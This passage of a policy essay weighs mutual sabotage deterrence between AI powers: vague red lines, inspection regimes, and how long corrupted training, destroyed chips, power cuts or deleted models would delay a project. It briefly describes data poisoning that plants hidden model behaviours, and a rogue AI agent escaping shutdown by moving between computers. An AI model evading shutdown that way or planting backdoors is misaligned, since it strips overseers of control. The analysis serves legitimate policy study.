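Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguous red lines by comparing them to laws that require people to act "reasonably", which constrain behavior even though nobody has defined the word exactly. They accept that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague, and expect governments to clarify their limits through continuing talks. The comparison has a weakness, because a court can hear evidence from both sides before deciding what was reasonable, while a state considering sabotage would have to judge its rival alone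 and often in secret.

If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja would use early, mild sabotage as a warning. A government can tolerate more mistakes if the result is a lost week of training instead of a bombed data center. But a rival that was sabotaged after a false alarm, when it had stayed within the limits, would learn that its permitted work was also a target and would have less reason to keep respecting those limits.

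They also dispute how quickly a crossing would lead to superintelligence. Abecassis worries that fully automated research could move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the transition taking months to years, which they consider plenty of time. Mowshowitz's pessimistic extrapolation of less than a year to full recursive self-improvement doesn't settle this, because it covers only the time before the crossing.

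The time available to respond also depends on how soon the watching state notices the crossing. Suppose fully automated research would take nine months to produce superintelligence. If a first indicator appears after three months and a second confirms it three months later, the watching state has three months left to decide and act. Stuxnet took years to prepare, so the attackers would need access to the project before the red line was crossed. If the research took only six months, confirmation would come on the day it finished.

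Hendrycks and Khoja add that if automated research proves too close to superintelligence to be a useful red line, better monitoring could help states commit to earlier ones.

### What inspectors and monitored chips would add

A monitoring agreement could reduce false alarms without making a state wait for a second indicator. In the earlier example, suppose access to the rival's records cut the rate of false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent and the indicator still detected 80 percent of crossings. Over 1,000 years there would be 40 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about 19 percent of alarms would be false, and the state would miss no more crossings than before.

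*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how such an agreement between the United States and China might work. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep records that were hard to falsify, and chips could use cryptography to confirm how much work they had done without revealing the details of the training. A joint body would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if they didn't match. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would get a warning before the other made a large advance.

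To detect fully automated research, inspectors would have to monitor the chips that run finished models as well as large training runs, because the research might consist of thousands of AI agents running small experiments. Inspectors could learn from chip records how much work the agents did, but not whether a person had told them to do it. To find that out, they would need information such as how often staff corrected the agents. OpenAI and Google have voluntarily published some figures of this kind, but a government preparing a secret bid for dominance would presumably stop its companies from doing so.

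Access that reassures a rival can also help it catch up. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that withholds such information from readers of an American nonprofit's report would probably withhold more from Chinese inspectors.

Daley finds a precedent in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a ban on underground tests required inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty and how much spying a government was willing to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, so it did not need inspectors. An AI agreement might similarly cover giant training runs and leave out automated research.

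### Whether threats can win the monitoring they need

Abecassis calls it circular to expect threats to win inspections, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threats.

Spies and satellites can already locate the largest data centers, so a state could demand access to those first. Poor information may be enough to support a mild threat, which could lead to slightly better information. Because monitoring can improve in steps, the charge of circularity may not be decisive, but the early threats would rest on the least reliable evidence.

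A state could also treat a refusal of inspections as the red line, since a refusal is easy to see, but a country may have other reasons to refuse besides hiding a banned program. Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of Iraq for four years partly because he feared exposing the country's weakness to Iran, and after the 2003 invasion the United States found no stockpiles of the weapons it had expected. An AI power might likewise refuse inspections to protect its companies' secrets or its military networks. Punishing it for refusing would be the kind of broad coercion that Abecassis expects states to resist.

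Daley's proposal avoids the circle by relying on a shared interest instead of a threat. If each country fears being surprised more than it values the chance to surprise the other, both have a reason to exchange warnings. The country that is behind might welcome such an exchange. The leader has less reason to agree if it thinks its lead could become permanent, which is also when its rival most needs to know what it is doing.

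## Whether sabotage could hold back an AI project for long

A state that finds and sabotages a dangerous AI project still needs the damage to last. No developer is publicly known to have lost a frontier training run to sabotage, so the best evidence about recovery comes from ordinary breakdowns, power failures, and the data centers that Iran hit with drones in March 2026.

### Corrupted training

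Training runs fail often even without sabotage. Meta reported in 2024 that a run for its Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, because software nearly always restarted it from a checkpoint without much human help.

These figures help both sides of the argument. A saboteur can hide one more failure among hundreds, but the developer already has the tools and habits to recover from failures. A crash costs very little. Sabotage does more harm if the run carries on and produces a worse model, because everything the chips do after the tampering may be wasted. The delay is then roughly

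delay = time to notice + time to find the cause + time to restore trust

Once the developer notices the problem, it has to go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering, and it loses the training time since then. It then has to confirm that the checkpoint is sound and find the cause, or the new run may go wrong in the same way. The table uses invented numbers and counts six months as 180 days.

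| How closely the developer monitors training | Days to notice | Days to find the cause | Days to restore trust | Delay per success | Successes needed for six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 days | 45 |
| Moderately | 7 | 5 | 2 | 14 days | 13 |
| Poorly | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 days | 3 |

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis writes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the run ended. That would put them near the top of the table, though he bases this on how developers work and has no measurements of recovery times. A saboteur who made the run only slightly worse might escape notice for longer but would also do less damage. If the chips' work became 10 percent less effective, a ten-month run would take about eleven months.

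The saboteur also needs the successes to stay unexplained. Barnett and Scher ask whether states could keep sabotaging each other at all, since the number of usable methods might shrink to zero as defenses improved. Suppose a first attempt has an 80 percent chance of working, and each attempt cuts the next one's chance by a fifth, to 64 percent, then 51 percent, and so on. However many attempts the saboteur makes, the average number of successes never exceeds

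0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4

At 14 days each, four successes cost the project 56 days.

The time needed to restore trust in a sabotaged model is the hardest part of the delay to estimate. Tampered data can give a model a hidden behavior that appears only in certain circumstances and leaves its ordinary test scores unchanged. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites research in which attempts to remove such behavior sometimes concealed it further. A hidden flaw causes no delay while nobody knows about it. If the developer discovers the tampering but can't tell what it changed, it may have to test the model for months or retrain it from scratch. A company using the model only for its own research might accept some risk of a remaining flaw, but an air force probably wouldn't.

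### Destroyed chips

A developer notices destroyed hardware almost immediately, but a checkpoint is no use without chips to run it on. The delay depends mainly on how long replacement takes:

delay ≈ share of chips destroyed × time to replace them

A project that loses all its chips and needs a year to replace them is delayed by a year. If it loses only half, it can continue at half speed during that year, so the delay is about six months, provided it had at least six months of full-speed work left.

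Abecassis doubts that a cyberattack could destroy most of a project's chips, noting that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach. AI hardware varies from site to site and belongs to different organizations, and staff who saw machines failing could turn off the rest. Losing 11 percent of the chips for a year would delay a project by about 40 days.

Spare capacity can make the delay much shorter. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, trains its most important model on 30,000 and uses the rest to serve customers and run smaller experiments. An attack destroys 40,000 chips, including all 30,000 used for training that model. The company still has 60,000, so it could restart the run on some of those, perhaps within weeks, and its customers would bear much of the loss. The run would need enough surviving chips with fast connections between them, which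 a company with many small sites might not have. A country under export controls might also have to wait far longer than a year for replacements.

### The data centers that Iran hit

Drones damaged three Amazon data centers during the 2026 Iran war. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near the third, in Bahrain (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out fires did further harm. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, saying that they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

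Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery from the start, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In mid-September, about six months later, it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (separate groups of data centers). It was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no completion date. But most customers had already resumed operations in other regions from backups or surviving data, according to an Amazon statement quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

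An AI developer would be in a similar position to those customers. It could continue while the wrecked site stayed closed if it had a recent checkpoint and enough chips abroad, but with neither, it might lose the model and the means to train another.

The distance between copies matters too. Amazon divides each region into at least three zones so that a fire or flood in one doesn't stop the others, but the zones are all within 100 kilometers of one another. The damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what this arrangement can withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

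Six months is an imperfect guide to how long a developer would need to rebuild. Amazon was working in a region under attack, and drone activity disrupted its Bahrain service again later in March (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*). Amazon may have seen little point in hurrying to install equipment that another drone could destroy. A government that thought its survival depended on an AI project would probably rebuild faster and somewhere safer.

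The attacks also gave governments a reason to protect their data centers. The Emirates is considering putting some underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. MAIM's proponents want the great powers to agree not to do this, but a country that has just lost data centers to drones has good reason to refuse.

### Loss of power or cooling

A data center that loses power stops working unless it has a backup, and one that loses cooling soon has to shut down to protect its chips. If nothing breaks, the developer loses the time the outage lasts and any work done since the last checkpoint. If the attack destroys specialized electrical or cooling equipment, the delay depends on how quickly a manufacturer can supply replacements.

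Backup power limits what a saboteur can achieve by cutting off the grid. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. They examine whether American authorities could shut down an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. The obstacles they found are mainly legal, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains. A foreign saboteur could ignore those legal obstacles but would still have to overcome the backup power.

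Northern Virginia has a high concentration of data centers, and they have a large amount of backup power. In July 2024, data centers there drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power after faults on the local grid. Their own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected them, according to the American Public Power Association. Most stayed off the grid for hours, until staff reconnected them manually, Power Magazine reports. On July 22, 2026, data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power after a single line failed. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) calls this the largest transfer to backup power that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced.

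These were accidents, and the power lines around the data centers mostly kept working. In a longer outage, the generators would need regular fuel deliveries. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their generators during a heat wave in July 2026, so American officials do expect data centers to manage on their generators for some time. But a developer might decide not to buy enough generators for an entire training site, because an interrupted run can resume from a checkpoint when the power returns.

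### Stolen and deleted models

Stealing a model doesn't delay its developer, and deleting one causes a serious delay only if the saboteur destroys every recent copy. Suppose retraining the model would take four months, and the saboteur has a 50 percent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. A developer with one copy would lose two months on average. With four copies, the chance of losing them all is one in 16, and the average delay is about a week.

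Keeping many copies in different places protects a developer against deletion, but each copy is another one that could be stolen. A developer worried about theft will therefore want very few copies, closely guarded. Keeping one copy offline in a vault would help with both problems, but the developer would have to update it regularly to avoid losing recent work.

### Concentrated sites and multiple developers

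Hendrycks and Khoja's view that AI projects are very vulnerable to attack has some support. Data centers have guards, fences and alarms to keep out intruders, but these don't protect against missiles. Digital security may be worse. Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, repeats a joke among researchers at an American company that it is "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China is probably spying on everything it does.

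The advocacy group accuses China of a coordinated campaign to steal and sabotage American AI. Its evidence of theft includes the conviction of Linwei Ding, whom an American jury found guilty in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. It has much less evidence of sabotage. Mahmood documents no Chinese attack on an American training run or data center, and describes such attacks as something China might try in the future. Mahmood's one actual example of tampering with a model's training data involves a Western researcher who planted a hidden behavior in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

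Even a saboteur who could badly damage one company would have to consider its competitors. Suppose three American companies are building the same kind of model, with the second company two months behind the leader and the third four months behind. Sabotage that delays the leader by a year delays the United States by only two months, because the second company then finishes first. To delay the country by six months, the saboteur has to set the leader back by six months, the second company by four and the third by two. If each successful attack causes a 14-day delay, that takes 27 successes, compared with 13 for the leader alone, even if the companies never warn one another.

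Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together have about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. A Chinese developer that lost a data center would therefore have more trouble finding spare chips. But China's computing power is spread across dozens of companies and universities, so a saboteur could not stop Chinese AI by attacking one of them.

### Exercises in which both sides sabotage each other

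Abecassis has often seen American and Chinese teams covertly sabotage each other's AI projects in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Both sides kept developing AI, though more slowly, which he describes as a stable pattern. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development.

If each project lost a quarter of its speed, two years of work would take two years and eight months. The extra eight months would be useful for safety research or negotiations, but each side would have to put up with continual attacks, and neither would have given up the race.

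Abecassis acknowledges that his sample is limited. Suppose he had watched ten games, and sabotage could really halt AI development in a fifth of them. The chance of seeing no such game would be

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

so even ten games without a halt could not rule out that possibility. More games with the same rules might not help much either. Somebody has to decide how much progress a successful attack costs, and if the rules or the referee always make it a few weeks, no team can halt its opponent's project with one attack. The exercises are better evidence about what players choose to do. It is informative that the teams kept sabotaging each other, and that being sabotaged did not persuade them to stop racing.

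### AI in attack and defense

Fearon expected AI to help both hackers and defenders, and in 2026 it did. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Three months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Experts had previously needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer.

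A proof covers only the property it states. It can show that a program will never crash from a certain kind of memory error, but it doesn't stop an employee with a valid password from deleting a model, and it doesn't protect against drones.

Faster repairs would also make a stockpile of cyber weapons less useful. Suppose a software flaw normally lasts a year before someone fixes it, and an attacker needs six months to find it and prepare to use it. The attacker then has a working weapon for six months. If AI reduces the flaw's life to two months and the preparation to one, the weapon lasts only a month. A state could still attack successfully if it kept finding new flaws, but it couldn't prepare an attack years ahead and hold it until a rival crossed a red line.

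Defenders may take years to check all the old software they depend on, and until then attackers could have the advantage.

### Models that outlive their developers

Nuclear sabotage is a poor guide to AI sabotage when a developer publishes its model's weights. Destroying the developer's computers doesn't affect the copies other people have downloaded, and no government can find and delete them all. A bomb design can be copied too, but building the bomb still takes uranium or plutonium, while running a published model takes only chips.

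Once a model is published, a saboteur also has to prevent others from training it further. Barnett and Scher note that a large training run might be relatively easy to sabotage, but that a small amount of further training on an existing model could be very hard to detect or stop. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If 5 percent more training could make a model of that size dangerous, the extra training would take 2 × 10²³ operations, which a thousand H100 chips could do in a few days.

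Running a finished model takes less computing power than training one. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a model are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those able to train it. They add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI agent can move to other computers faster than officials can find it. A state's engineers could also move a finished model before an attack, so sabotage has a better chance of stopping a project while the model is still in training.

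### Harm to customers

Data centers also have many more civilian users than uranium plants. After the drone strikes in March 2026, people in the Emirates could not pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. eMarketer's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists problems at the ride service Careem, two payment apps and several financial companies, including the bank Emirates NBD. Chan describes the disruption as local and limited compared with earlier software failures at Amazon, which affected users worldwide. But customers who kept their only copy of some data in an affected zone lost it permanently.

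A strike on a site used only for training could also hurt customers. In the example of the company with 100,000 chips, the developer restarted its training run by taking chips from paying users. A government that prioritized its AI project would be choosing to pass the damage on to customers.

The effects of attacks on electricity could spread further. PJM reports that when the data centers in Virginia suddenly left the grid in July 2026, voltage and frequency jumped and operators had to act quickly to control them. Corrupting a single training run harms the fewest outsiders, but it is also the method a developer recovers from soonest.

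### A small holdout

A small country that defied a worldwide limit would be easier to set back than the United States or China in some ways and harder in others.

| | Great power | Small holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training | Many experts can look for the cause | A few experts may need longer |
| Destroyed chips | Other sites can take over | There may be no other site and no legal supplier |
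| Lost grid power | Large sites need a great deal of backup power | A few generators may be enough |
| Deleted model | Copies probably exist at several sites | Fewer copies, but a published model can replace some of the loss |
| Other developers | Competitors continue | There may be none |
| AI for cyber defense | Has the strongest systems | Depends on published or older systems |
| Harm to civilians | Customers in many countries may suffer | Few may suffer, unless the project shares a site with ordinary services |

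A holdout and a large American company differ most in how quickly they could replace hardware. If a holdout lost all 1,000 of its chips and smugglers could bring in 50 a month, it would need 20 months to replace them. A large American company might make up the same loss in a day by moving work to another building. The holdout would have less trouble with electricity, since 1,000 H100 chips and their cooling need only about 1.5 megawatts.

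Sabotage that missed some of the holdout's chips might delay its project very little. If 100 of the 1,000 chips survived at a second site, they could do the further training in the DeepSeek example in about a month.
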